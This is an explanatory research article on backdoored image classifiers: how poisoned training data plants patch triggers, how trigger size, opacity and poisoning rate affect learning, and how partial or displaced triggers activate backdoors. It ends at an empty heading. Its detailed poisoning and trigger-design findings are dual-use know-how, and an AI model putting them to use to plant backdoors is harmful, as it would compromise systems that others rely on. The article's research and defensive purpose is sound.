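# Partial and Small Triggers in Backdoored Image Classifiers: How Much of a Trigger Activates a Backdoor

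## What is a trigger, and what does it mean to show only part of it?

A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives an answer chosen by an attacker whenever a picture contains a certain planted pattern. The pattern is the trigger, and the answer is the target class. A trigger can be as simple as a small white square in the corner of the image. Testing the model on ordinary pictures will not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contain the trigger.

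Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017 and have invented many triggers. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence. Triggers can be visible or nearly invisible, confined to a small patch or spread over the whole image, and fixed or different from one image to the next. A small, visible patch that stays the same is the easiest kind to reason about. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers designed most defences for one family of image classifier and for fixed triggers.

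Outside the laboratory, cameras rarely capture a trigger intact. A sticker on a road sign may be half hidden by a branch, faded by the sun, or too far away. A defender who searches a model for a hidden trigger also needs to know how small a pattern to look for.

### How a classifier learns, and how poison gets in

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and outputs a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The classifier computes these probabilities through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a non-linear function to it. The result for a given image is the neuron's activation.

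During training, developers feed the network images with known labels, use a loss function to measure how far its probabilities are from those labels, and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Most networks in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image to detect local patterns such as edges. Newer work also uses vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and mix information between all of them. The most common test set is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as deer and truck.

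Training doesn't check whether labels are correct, so an attacker who can add images to the training set can plant a backdoor without touching the network. This is called poisoning. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the basic method using MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, added either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave each copy the label they wanted the trigger to produce. They then trained an ordinary convolutional network on the originals and the copies together. The digit in a poisoned copy doesn't match its label, so the network can only reduce its loss on those copies by using the corner.

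Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, and the backdoored network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, which was 99.5% accurate, so a buyer who checked accuracy on clean images would have accepted the model.

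After testing its attack on MNIST, BadNets repeated it on a more realistic system that finds and classifies US traffic signs. It used three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger were classified as speed-limit signs. The backdoored network also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

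The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. On MNIST the attack succeeded with a rate of 10%. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of trigger properties, divides the number of poisoned images by the size of the original training set, while *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) divides by the total including the poisoned images. If an attacker adds 5,000 poisoned copies to 50,000 clean images, the rate is 10% by the first method and 9.1% by the second. This difference is harmless, but rates vary more between experiments. Li and colleagues poisoned 25% of their training data for the basic patch attack, and Abad and colleagues consider large rates somewhat unrealistic because they can damage the model's ordinary performance.

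### The stamping formula

One line of arithmetic describes how a patch trigger gets onto an image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the stamped image, p is the pattern and m is the mask. The mask is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel (or for each colour value of each pixel), and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The image is unchanged where m is 0, replaced by the pattern where m is 1, and mixed with the pattern where m is in between. For example, if an image pixel has a bright value of 200 and the pattern pixel is black, with a value of 0, then m = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 0 = 160, a slightly darker pixel that few people would notice.

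For the basic BadNets patch, m is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the blended version, in which m is well below 1, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The formula does not cover some attacks that bend the image slightly or compute a different disturbance for each picture, because they have no single m and p. For those attacks, it is much less obvious what "part of the trigger" means.

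The mask can also be used to measure the trigger's size, most simply by counting the pixels where m is above 0. A 3×3 patch, the size that Li and colleagues used, has 9 pixels, which is 0.9% of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image. On a 224×224 image, a common input size for larger networks, the same patch covers 9 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.02%. It would have to grow to 21×21 to cover 0.9% of the larger image. Describing a trigger as "3×3" is therefore not very informative without the image size. Abad and colleagues collected the trigger sizes from earlier papers on patch attacks and found that they ranged from a single pixel to a quarter of the image.

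Adding up the values in the mask gives a different ranking. A solid 3×3 patch has a mask sum of 9, and the same patch at an opacity of 0.2 has a sum of 1.8. A faint pattern spread at 0.2 over a whole CIFAR-10 image has a sum of about 205, more than twenty times that of the solid patch, though it may be far harder to see. Whether a trigger counts as "small" depends on whether a researcher is measuring pixels, mask sum or visibility.

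### Small in training, or partial at test time

The question "how small can a trigger be?" hides two different questions, and it is easy to answer one with evidence about the other.

Training a network on data poisoned with a one-pixel trigger instead of a nine-pixel one tests whether the network learns a backdoor from the smaller trigger. This requires training a new network for each trigger size. If a network has already learned a nine-pixel trigger, stamping only four of those pixels on a test image tests whether part of the trigger activates the backdoor. The same network can be used for every such test, with a different version of the test set each time.

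The BadNets result on MNIST concerns the learning question. One pixel was enough there because the training set contained many images in which that pixel decided the label. The result doesn't show that one pixel of a larger trigger would have any effect. A network trained on the nine-pixel patch is given images with all nine pixels or none of them, so the training labels don't specify what should happen at four pixels. Only measurement can show how the network will classify such an image.

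For the first few years hardly anyone made that measurement. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, a study of backdoors in face recognition, pointed out that researchers typically tested their attacks with the exact trigger used in training. Such a test is realistic only if the attacker controls every pixel that reaches the model, which is not the case when the image first passes through a camera or an image-processing step. Li and colleagues made a similar criticism that year about image classifiers in general.

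### Four ways to show less

There are four simple ways to show a network less of a trigger than it learned: cover part of it, fade it, shrink it or move it. These are quite different operations in the formula.

Covering part of a trigger means setting the mask m to 0 at some of the trigger's pixels, so that the original image shows there instead. The remaining pixels form a partial trigger, and it matters which pixels are missing as well as how many. A real obstacle differs slightly because it also hides the original image, as when a branch covers both a sticker and the sign behind it.

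Fading a trigger means multiplying the whole mask by a number below 1, so that every pixel of the pattern remains but is weaker. What counts as "full strength" is a convention. Pasquini and Böhme blended their trigger at 0.7 throughout, following the attack they were examining, so even the unaltered trigger let some of the face show through. Fading is also different from changing the pattern's own brightness, which Li and colleagues did while leaving the mask alone. Fading and darkening a grey patch look identical on a black background, but on a white background fading moves the patch towards white and darkening moves it towards black.

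Covering part of a trigger and fading all of it can reduce the mask sum by the same amount but produce very different images. A solid 4×4 patch has a mask sum of 16. Covering half of its pixels reduces the sum to 8, and so does fading all of them to half strength. Covering leaves half the shape at full contrast, while fading leaves the whole shape at half contrast. There is no good reason to expect a network to treat these images alike, so a claim that "half the trigger" activates a backdoor should specify whether the trigger was covered or faded.

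Shrinking redraws the pattern over fewer pixels. It is the messiest of the four for a small patch, because too few pixels remain to draw the same picture. The software has to average neighbouring pixels, which turns a fine black-and-white checkerboard plain grey. Pasquini and Böhme mention that resizing adds artefacts of this kind. If a shrunken trigger fails, the cause may be its smaller size, its changed colours, or both.

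Unlike the other changes, moving a trigger leaves all of it in the image. It belongs here because less of the trigger is where it was during training. A 3×3 patch shifted sideways by one pixel still covers six of its nine original positions, but after a shift of three pixels it covers none. Li and colleagues found that a shift of two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%, which is a bit surprising for networks whose filters slide over the entire image.

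Photographing a trigger usually changes it in several of these ways at once. A sticker seen from further away is smaller, sits elsewhere in the frame and loses contrast. Pasquini and Böhme altered only the trigger and then stamped it on an untouched face, so any change in the outcome comes from the trigger. Li and colleagues also tested a defence that shrinks the whole stamped image and pads the edges, which shrinks and moves both the trigger and the object in the picture. This defence is realistic, but it is harder to tell which change affected the outcome.

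### Counting successes properly

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate: the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In symbols, with f for the model, y for the true class and t for the target class:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(x′) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition after the bar restricts the count to images that do not already belong to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the rate this way, as do Li and colleagues and *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026). The survey by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, instead defines it over all test images that carry the trigger, including those from the target class.

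Counting test images that already belong to the target class can make a trigger appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size and the trigger has no effect. If the model recognises 95% of the target-class images, those images alone give an "attack success rate" of 9.5%. This matters little for a full trigger that scores 99%, but it is most of the result for a partial trigger that scores 12%.

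Even the stricter definition needs a companion. Models make mistakes, and some of those mistakes land in the target class with no trigger anywhere in sight. The share of images from other classes that do so is the trigger-free rate:

trigger-free rate = Pr[ f(x) = t | y ≠ t ]

In an invented example, a model assigns 90% of triggered images to the target class, and 12% of the same images when they carry no trigger, so the trigger adds 78 percentage points. With half of the trigger covered, the rate falls to 15%, which is only three points above the rate without a trigger. On a few hundred test images, that difference could easily be noise, but the 15% reported alone would look like a weak but working backdoor.

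The trigger-free rate depends on the task. If a ten-class model misclassifies 5% of images, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns only about 0.6% of images from other classes to any particular class, so leaving out the trigger-free rate does little harm. In a two-class problem, every misclassified image from the other class is labeled as the target class, so a model that gets 12% of those images wrong has a trigger-free rate of 12%.

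The trigger-free rate also misses errors caused by the patch hiding part of the picture, which can occur even in a network that has no backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the yellow square alone lowered a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. Some of those extra errors could fall into the target class and be mistaken for the effect of a backdoor. To control for this, researchers can test the same patch on a clean model or a different patch on the backdoored one. In 2017, Chen and colleagues used the second control. They reported how often a wrong trigger produced the target class, and held that the figure should be 0% for a good attack. Their face-recognition tests normally counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, but they dropped that threshold for wrong triggers so that even low-confidence errors would count against the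 attack.

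## How small can a trigger be and still be learned?

A single pixel can plant a backdoor if it stands out and the training set contains enough examples of it. It is less clear how much a larger trigger helps, because the two broadest experiments on size led to opposite conclusions. All the experiments below use the same trigger in training and testing, except for one few-shot attack at the end. Results differ when the training and test triggers don't match.

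### Single pixels

In BadNets, Gu and colleagues added one bright pixel to MNIST digits. It made up 0.13% of the image (one of 784 pixels) and almost always activated the backdoor. Abad and colleagues list the larger pattern in that work as four pixels, and the poisoning rates as 10%, 30% and 50%. The larger pattern could hardly do better than the single pixel. MNIST is an easy case because the corners of its images are almost always black, so a bright corner pixel appears almost only in the poisoned copies.

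Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test, on medical images, in *Explainability Matters*. They used a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases. They put a black square on 40% of the training images and labelled those images with one chosen disease. The square ranged from 1×1 to 4×4 pixels, and they trained a convolutional network four times for each size. A patient can have several diseases at once, so the network gives each disease its own probability. They counted an attack as successful when the network gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 0.6 in a patient who didn't have it, and repeated the count with a threshold of 0.9.

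The single pixel reached 100% at both thresholds in its best epoch, or pass through the training data. By the same generous measure, the clean control reached 57.4% at the lower threshold and 26.8% at the higher one, and its results varied a lot from run to run. The higher threshold therefore gives more convincing evidence that the pixel worked.

In the worst epochs, however, the success rate rose sharply only when the square reached 3×3. Nwadike and colleagues also measured how well the network ranked the true diagnoses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 1×1 and 2×2 squares, the highest score on triggered images was 0.824, the same as the highest score on clean images. Apparently, in at least one epoch, the square had no effect on the network's diagnoses. For the 3×3 square, the highest scores were 0.704 on triggered images and 0.851 on clean ones. So the network could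 learn a one-pixel trigger, but less reliably than a nine-pixel one, even with 40% of the training set poisoned.

### Two studies that disagree about size

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, ran eight attacks under common settings and found that most of them were insensitive to trigger size. In 2023, Abad and colleagues concluded that size contributes more to success than the poisoning rate does. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

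| | Abad and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet, enlarged to between 64×64 and 224×224 | Mainly CIFAR-10 at 32×32 |
| Patch width | 4%, 6% and 8% of the image | 2 to 5 pixels, or 6% to 16% of the image |
| Opacity | Solid | 0.2 in the size experiment |
| Poisoning rate | 0.5% to 2% | 1% for BadNets |
| Training | Pretrained networks with most layers frozen | Clean networks retrained by the attacker |
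| Effect of a larger patch | Often a jump from failure to success | Less than 10 points for most attacks |

Abad and colleagues found that a slightly larger trigger sometimes raised the success rate sharply. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 1%, widening a black patch from 6% to 8% of the image raised the success rate of ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, from 40% to over 90%. In a similar comparison, GoogLeNet, a smaller network, went from around 10% to over 80%. Abad and colleagues counted images from the target class too, so a ten-class model with no backdoor should score about 10%, which means GoogLeNet had learned essentially nothing from the narrower patch.

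Saturation only partly reconciles the two studies. A bigger trigger can't improve an attack that already succeeds nearly every time, and two of the eight attacks in TrojanZoo scored 100% with a 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10. One of them adjusts the trigger and the network together, and the other trains the network's internal representation of triggered images. But saturation doesn't explain why BadNets gained so little, because it scored only 72.4% and had plenty of room to improve. Pang and colleagues name only one exception to the small gains, an attack based on reflections.

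The choice of patch sizes explains more. Pang and colleagues report that every attack failed with a 1×1 patch in this setting, and they left that size out of their plot. Their plotted range therefore starts just above the point where the attacks begin to work. Including the single pixel would have shown a large effect of size between one pixel and four. Their range is also higher, relative to image size, than the range in the later study by Abad and colleagues. A 3×3 patch spans 9.4% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, which is a larger share than the largest patch spans in that study.

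This comparison reverses if patch size is measured in pixels. Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128×128, so their patches were roughly 5 to 10 pixels wide, compared with 2 to 5 for Pang and colleagues. Neither measure of size makes the two experiments directly comparable.

Training is probably the biggest difference. In most of the networks that Abad and colleagues used, only the final layer and some normalisation settings could change. The frozen layers had learned to recognise ordinary objects, and the final layer could only use whatever trace of the patch they passed on. A larger patch presumably leaves a larger trace. When Abad and colleagues froze AlexNet, an older network, in the same way, the success rate was nearly 0%. It began to rise once they unfroze all the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

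Pang and colleagues gave the attacker control of training. Their attacker places each poisoned image in the same batch as its clean original, so the batch contains pairs of pictures that differ only in trigger and label. BadNets scored 72.4% with this pairing and 59.3% when they mixed the poisoned images into the dataset, as an attacker who can only supply data would have to. This 13-point difference is larger than what most attacks gained from enlarging the patch from 2×2 to 5×5.

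Results on larger images also suggest that training affects whether a small trigger is learned. Pang and colleagues reached a 90.0% success rate with BadNets and a solid 3×3 patch on 224×224 images from ten ImageNet classes. Abad and colleagues put patches up to about 18 pixels wide in the corners of TinyImageNet images enlarged to 224×224, and in most cases the success rate was around 0%. The comparison isn't clean because the tasks had different numbers of classes, but patch size can't explain the difference in success rates.

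The claim that size matters more than poisoning rate also needs qualifying. Abad and colleagues base it on cases where the rate made a drastic difference with a 4% patch and almost none with a large one. But when a wide patch already succeeds nearly every time at the lowest rate, adding more poisoned images can't raise its success rate much. Their ranges for size and rate were at least comparable, since doubling the width from 4% to 8% quadruples the patch's area, and raising the rate from 0.5% to 2% quadruples the number of poisoned images.

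### Why a few pixels are enough

A small patch is unusually easy for a network to learn, even when it covers only four pixels out of a thousand. It has the same pixel values in every poisoned image, so a single filter can respond to all of them, whereas a deer can face either way, stand in snow or grass, and fill the frame or only a corner of it.

Abad and colleagues compared the patch with two attacks that alter the whole image. SSBA adds a different faint disturbance to each image, and WaNet warps each image slightly. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the patch reached 99%, SSBA 90% and WaNet 59%. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. Covering the whole image therefore doesn't make a trigger easy to learn. The comparison doesn't prove that the patch is easier to learn because it is the same in every image, since the whole-image triggers are also much harder to see.

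A network can learn a constant patch even when its location varies. Nwadike and colleagues also trained a network with the black square at random locations, and it reached 96.3% at the lower threshold even in its worst epoch.

The patch also predicts the label perfectly, because in a standard poisoning attack every training image with the patch has the target label. Antlers are good evidence for "deer", but they are less reliable because some deer have none. The patch loses this advantage when clean images contain the same pattern. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, black patches in the corners of MNIST images had low success rates because the corners were already black, while white patches in the same places worked.

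High contrast can make up for a trigger's small size. Abad and colleagues report that, for GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 with a 4% patch and a 0.5% poisoning rate, a black patch had about 10% success and a white one almost 90%. The patches were in different corners, but they saw no noticeable difference between corners for patches this small.

All of this suggests putting a trigger where clean images vary little, since an unusual value there is easy to tell apart from ordinary variation. The MNIST results fit this idea well, as a patch in the middle of the image, where the digit is, had to reach 8% of the width before it began to work. But on TinyImageNet, patches in the middle worked and patches in the corners mostly failed. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because TinyImageNet objects are often off-centre, and conclude that no position or colour is best for every dataset.

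### A statistical account of magnitude and direction

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, put the problem in mathematical form. They consider two classes, and treat an image (or a network's internal representation of it) as a vector x. Each training example has a probability ρ of being poisoned, which replaces it as follows:

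(x, y) → (x + η, target class)

Here η is the trigger, a fixed vector that shifts every poisoned example by the same amount. Its magnitude is the ordinary length of that vector:

‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + η₂² + …)

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's expected loss, on both clean and triggered inputs, is at most a constant multiple of what a cleanly trained model achieves on clean inputs. They find that success depends on the poisoning rate, the magnitude and direction of the trigger η, and the distribution of the clean data. For a given magnitude, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off fastest, so that triggered images land where there are almost no clean images.

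The minimum magnitude also depends on the clean data, and it can be arbitrarily small if the clean data lie within a subspace. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every clean image, any brightness above zero in that pixel identifies a poisoned image. MNIST comes close to this, which helps explain why one pixel was enough for BadNets.

These results assume that the density of each class decreases in every direction away from the class mean, at least far from the mean. Gaussian distributions have this property, but photographs of deer may well not. The results also assume that the loss function is reasonably smooth and that η is the same for every image. A solid patch violates the last assumption because it replaces the pixels beneath it, so a white patch changes a dark corner a lot and a bright sky hardly at all. The theory therefore can't be used to predict how many pixels a particular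 network needs.

It is still useful for looking at the TrojanZoo numbers. If a solid patch changes each pixel it covers by an amount c, a square patch k pixels wide with opacity a has magnitude k × a × c. The table below lists this magnitude, in units of c, alongside the mask sum and the success rate that Pang and colleagues measured for BadNets.

| Images | Trigger | Mask sum | Magnitude | Success rate |
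|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3×3 square, opacity 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 scattered pixels, opacity 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3×3 square, solid | 9 | 3 | 94.5% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 3×3 square, solid | 9 | 3 | 90.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 7×7 square, opacity 0.2 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 11.4% |

The two ImageNet triggers have nearly the same mask sum, yet the small solid patch worked and the large faint one failed completely. The solid patch has the larger magnitude, because squaring each change gives more weight to a few strong changes than to many weak ones. Magnitude also accounts for the single-pixel results. A solid pixel has a magnitude of 1, the same as a 5×5 patch at an opacity of 0.2. Pang and colleagues found that most attacks did about as well with one solid pixel on CIFAR-10 as with larger faint patches, and the attack that adjusts trigger and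 network together reached 99.7%. A pixel at an opacity of 0.2 has a magnitude of only 0.2, and every attack failed with it.

A trigger's success doesn't depend only on its magnitude. Scattering the nine pixels at random, apparently at the same opacity, raised the success rate by 25 points without changing the mask sum or the magnitude. Pang and colleagues suggest that removing the square shape gives an attack more room to optimise the trigger, but this explanation fits BadNets poorly, because BadNets doesn't optimise its trigger. A better guess is that isolated odd pixels are rarer in photographs than small uniform squares, so scattering the pixels would change the trigger's direction to a better one, in the sense of Wang and colleagues. These experiments didn't test that guess.

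Whether a model learns a trigger also depends on the clean data. A trigger of magnitude 0.6 reached 72.4% attack success on CIFAR-10, while one of magnitude 1.4 had no effect on ImageNet.

### Flexible models and enough examples

In the theory, an almost invisible trigger can be enough if clean images never vary in its direction. Real training makes this harder, and a linear classifier shows why. Such a classifier computes a score w · x + b and chooses the class according to the score's sign. A trigger changes the score by w · η, which is at most ‖w‖ × ‖η‖. If a clean image lies a distance M on the wrong side of zero, the trigger can only flip it when

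‖w‖ ≥ M / ‖η‖

Halving the trigger's magnitude doubles the minimum size of the weights. Developers commonly add a penalty on large weights to the loss, a technique called regularisation, and this penalty makes faint triggers harder to learn.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured this effect. They trained classifiers on the loss

L(clean) + β · L(poisoned) + λ · Ω(w)

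where Ω is the penalty on the weights and λ its strength. At β = 0 the classifier ignores the poisoned examples, and at β = 1 they count in full. As β rises, the loss on triggered test images falls, and the steeper the fall, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues doubled the patch width from 3×3 to 6×6 on MNIST and from 8×8 to 16×16 on CIFAR-10. In both cases the classifiers learned the backdoor faster, especially those with weak regularisation.

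Cinà and colleagues also found settings that gave high accuracy on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed. These settings are useful to a defender, but there were fewer of them when the trigger was larger. The patch-size experiments used simple two-class models, with 1,500 training images per task. For CIFAR-10, the model worked on features from a pretrained AlexNet. The researchers did not vary patch size on deep networks.

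They did vary the poisoning rate on deep networks, using a faint pattern spread over the whole image. After ten epochs, ResNet-18 assigned 41.6% of triggered images to the attacker's class when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and 88.0% when 15% was. ResNet-50, which has more layers, reached 72.0% and 94.4% at the same rates. Abad and colleagues likewise found that networks with more capacity were more vulnerable. The smallest trigger that works on one network may therefore fail on a smaller network. All the networks in these size experiments are convolutional, so the pixel counts would need to be tested on vision transformers.

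The poisoning rate and the trigger's size can partly substitute for each other. Poisoning more images increases the trigger's share of the loss, much as a higher β does. A clearer trigger lets the network reduce that loss with a smaller change to its weights. This fits Abad and colleagues' observation that extra poisoned images helped most when the patch was small. An attacker who can poison only a few images has a reason to use a bigger or brighter patch, although people will notice it more easily.

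This substitution has a limit. In few-shot learning, a developer teaches a pretrained network new classes from a handful of images. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, tested BadNets on tasks with five classes and five training images per class. Their 16×16 patch on an 84×84 image covered 19% of the image's width, more than twice the widest patch that Abad and colleagues used. With a common fine-tuning method, the attack succeeded on 36.2% of triggered images, only 17 points more than the 19.2% that a clean model already assigned to the target class. Accuracy on clean images fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

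According to Liu and colleagues, the network had too few images to learn both the classes and the trigger, so it overfitted to one or the other. They also plotted the pretrained network's features and found that images with the BadNets patch lay very close to clean images. A large patch doesn't help much if it barely changes those features.

Liu and colleagues then designed a pattern of the same size to push those features as far as possible from their clean values, and the success rate rose to 89.1%. Unlike the other attacks here, theirs put the pattern only on test images. In training, it made faint changes to every image, which moved the features of target-class images towards those of images with the pattern and moved the features of other images away from them. These changes may have contributed to the improvement, but the area of the patch did not, because it stayed the same.

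## How much of a learned trigger must be present to activate the backdoor?

How much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor depends on the image and on which part of the trigger is visible. Half of a trigger can be enough for one image but not for another. Some backdoored networks assign many images to the target class even without a trigger, so a fragment can appear to activate the backdoor when it has no effect.

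### Covering a trigger on 2,622 faces

*Trembling triggers* contains an unusually careful test of partial triggers. Pasquini and Böhme used a face recogniser that other researchers had backdoored and published, and did not retrain it themselves. The network classifies each face as one of 2,622 people. Its trigger is a patterned square that the other researchers computed from the clean network before retraining that network on faces containing the square.

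The test set had one photograph of each of 2,622 people, so at most one photograph could belong to the target class, and including it in the success rate makes no difference. With the full trigger, the network assigned 89% of the photographs to the target person and recognised 10% correctly. Without a trigger, it recognised about 75% correctly, three percentage points below the clean network.

Pasquini and Böhme altered the trigger in 18 ways before blending it into the photographs. Five of the alterations removed pixels from the upper left, the lower right, the centre, the outer edge, or random positions. The researchers could compare these five at the same number of missing pixels.

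Removing the lower-right or outer part lowered the success rate as much as removing that many pixels at random, but removing the upper-left or inner part lowered it much more. The success rate therefore falls below 50% at a different point for each part, so no single figure for how much of this trigger must be present is right for all of them.

The backdoor did survive slight damage to the trigger. Pasquini and Böhme found no invisible change that brought the success rate below 50%. The full trigger also worked on nearly all of 1,000 photographs of people absent from the network's training data. As the researchers altered the trigger, the success rate generally fell more slowly for these photographs than for those of people in the training data. They suggest this is because the network has learned no competing identity for a stranger's face.

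### Why the centre and the upper left mattered more

The square had the same position in every photograph, but the faces varied in size and position, so the square covered the mouth in some photographs, touched only the edge of the face in others, and missed the face completely in still others. Pasquini and Böhme suggest that the upper-left part of the square may have mattered because of what it covered. If that part lay closest to the face, removing it would expose more of the person as well as reduce the trigger.

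They don't explain why the centre mattered, beyond noting that some parts of a trigger are more relevant than others. The network may rely on small intact pieces of the pattern. For example, a 10×10 trigger contains 64 complete 3×3 blocks, each of which fits a 3×3 filter exactly. Removing the outermost ring takes away 36 pixels and leaves 36 complete blocks. Removing the central 6×6 square also takes away 36 pixels but leaves no complete blocks, because the remaining frame is only two pixels wide.

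This would explain the damage from a missing centre, but not the effect of random removal. Removing 36 of the 100 pixels at random leaves about one complete block on average, so it should be almost as harmful as removing the centre, but in the experiment it was no worse than removing the outer part. More likely, the central pixels of this trigger had more influence on the network.

Unequal influence doesn't fully explain the results either, because removing the outer pixels weakened the trigger as much as removing pixels at random. If the central pixels had more influence, removing the outer ones should have weakened it less. My best guess is a mixture of explanations, in which random removal spares some of the influential pixels but breaks up the pattern.

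The importance of the centre doesn't seem to be general. Pasquini and Böhme repeated the tests on a second backdoored network, which estimates age and has a different square trigger, and found that all five kinds of removal had very similar effects.

Shrinking the trigger also hurt the attack on the face recogniser much more than enlarging it did. This may be because the square's centre stayed in place, so a square shrunk to 80% of its width covers only 64% of its original area, while one enlarged to 120% still covers all of it. Displacement can't explain the difference, because points at the edge of the pattern move equally far either way. Shrinking also averages away fine detail, which enlarging mostly preserves.

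Raising the trigger's contrast or opacity, or moving it towards the middle of the picture, made it work better than the original. The trigger used in training is therefore not necessarily the one that activates the backdoor most strongly.

### Success with the whole trigger covered

Covering the entire trigger should bring the success rate close to zero, but it didn't. Pasquini and Böhme sorted the untouched photographs by where the square would have been, and ran both the clean and the backdoored network on them. None of the photographs in this table contains a trigger:

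| Where the square would fall | Clean network: correct | Backdoored network: correct | Backdoored network: target person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the face | 54% | 48% | 32% |
| On the edge of the face | 98% | 95% | 3% |
| On the edge and the mouth | 97% | 91% | 6% |

The clean network assigned almost none of these photographs to the target person. It had trouble with the first group, apparently because the faces were small. Retraining on poisoned images seems to have made the network default to the target person when it couldn't recognise a face.

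These figures also give a rough trigger-free rate for the whole test set. About 40% of the photographs must be in the first group for the three groups to average 75% accuracy, which puts the overall trigger-free rate at about 15%. The rate could be higher, because Pasquini and Böhme remark that correct answers and target answers added up to nearly 100% in all their tests, which would imply about 25% once the trigger is gone.

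The trigger looked most effective on photographs where it missed the face, but part of that advantage existed even without the trigger. A study that used only photographs with small faces would have overestimated the effect of a trigger fragment.

The age-estimation network is a more extreme case. Attackers wanted it to answer "0–2 years" whenever the trigger appeared. The full trigger produced that answer for slightly less than 85% of images, and the rate never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. The original network was only about 55% accurate, and after poisoning, almost all the errors were "0–2 years" answers. Pasquini and Böhme counted every such answer as a success, so if the test set included infants, some of those successes were correct classifications.

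A fairer measure than the raw success rate is the share of the trigger's effect that remains:

share of effect kept = (partial rate − trigger-free rate) / (full rate − trigger-free rate)

Suppose a partial trigger scores 50% on each network. On the face recogniser, which scores 15% with no trigger and 89% with the full trigger, the partial trigger keeps (50 − 15) / (89 − 15), or about 47%, of the effect. On the age network, where those rates are 40% and 85%, it keeps (50 − 40) / (85 − 40), or about 22%. A claim that a partial trigger "worked" therefore means little without the trigger-free and full-trigger rates.

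### From single images to an average curve

Success rates usually decline gradually as a trigger disappears, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor itself becomes gradually less reliable. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a trigger has nine pixels, and each visible pixel adds 2 to the network's score for the target class. Three images differ in how strongly the network favours their true class. The first switches to the target class when the trigger adds more than 6, the second when it adds more than 10, and the third when it adds more than 14.

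| Visible pixels | Added score | Images that switch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 | None | 0% |
| 4 or 5 | 8 or 10 | First | 33% |
| 6 or 7 | 12 or 14 | First and second | 67% |
| 8 or 9 | 16 or 18 | All three | 100% |

Each image has a sharp threshold of four, six or eight trigger pixels. The success rate rises in steps only because the thresholds differ between images. With thousands of images, the steps would merge into a smooth curve, even though each image would still have a sharp threshold.

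In general, let M be the score that an image needs before it switches, and let each of k visible pixels add w. Then

success rate at k pixels = Pr[ M < w · k ]

The curve describes how M varies across the test images. At k = 0 it gives the trigger-free rate. A success rate of 67% at six pixels doesn't mean that any particular image has a 67% chance of switching. The same network and trigger can produce different curves on two test sets if one set contains more images that are hard for the network to classify.

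In this model, all pixels are equally useful. Suppose instead that one pixel adds 10 and the other eight add 1 each, for the same total of 18. Four visible pixels that include the strong one add 13, enough to switch the first two images. Four weak pixels add only 4 and switch none. The success rate for four of nine pixels now depends on which four are visible, so a researcher would have to test many sets of four and report the spread. The face recogniser behaved more like this version than the first.

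The model fails if pixels count only in combination. A network could add 18 when all nine pixels are present and nothing when any are missing, so every image would switch only when all nine are present. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes backdoors of this kind that use whole objects instead of pixels. A person wearing both a hat and a bow tie activates the backdoor, but the network correctly identifies someone who wears only one of them.

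The image underneath the trigger also matters. If the missing trigger pixels expose part of a face, the evidence for the true class grows, so M rises while the trigger's contribution falls. The same calculation can be done with a layer's activations. The backdoor direction is the average shift in these activations that the full trigger causes, and a partial trigger might move an image only part of the way along it.

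### All nine pixels in the wrong place

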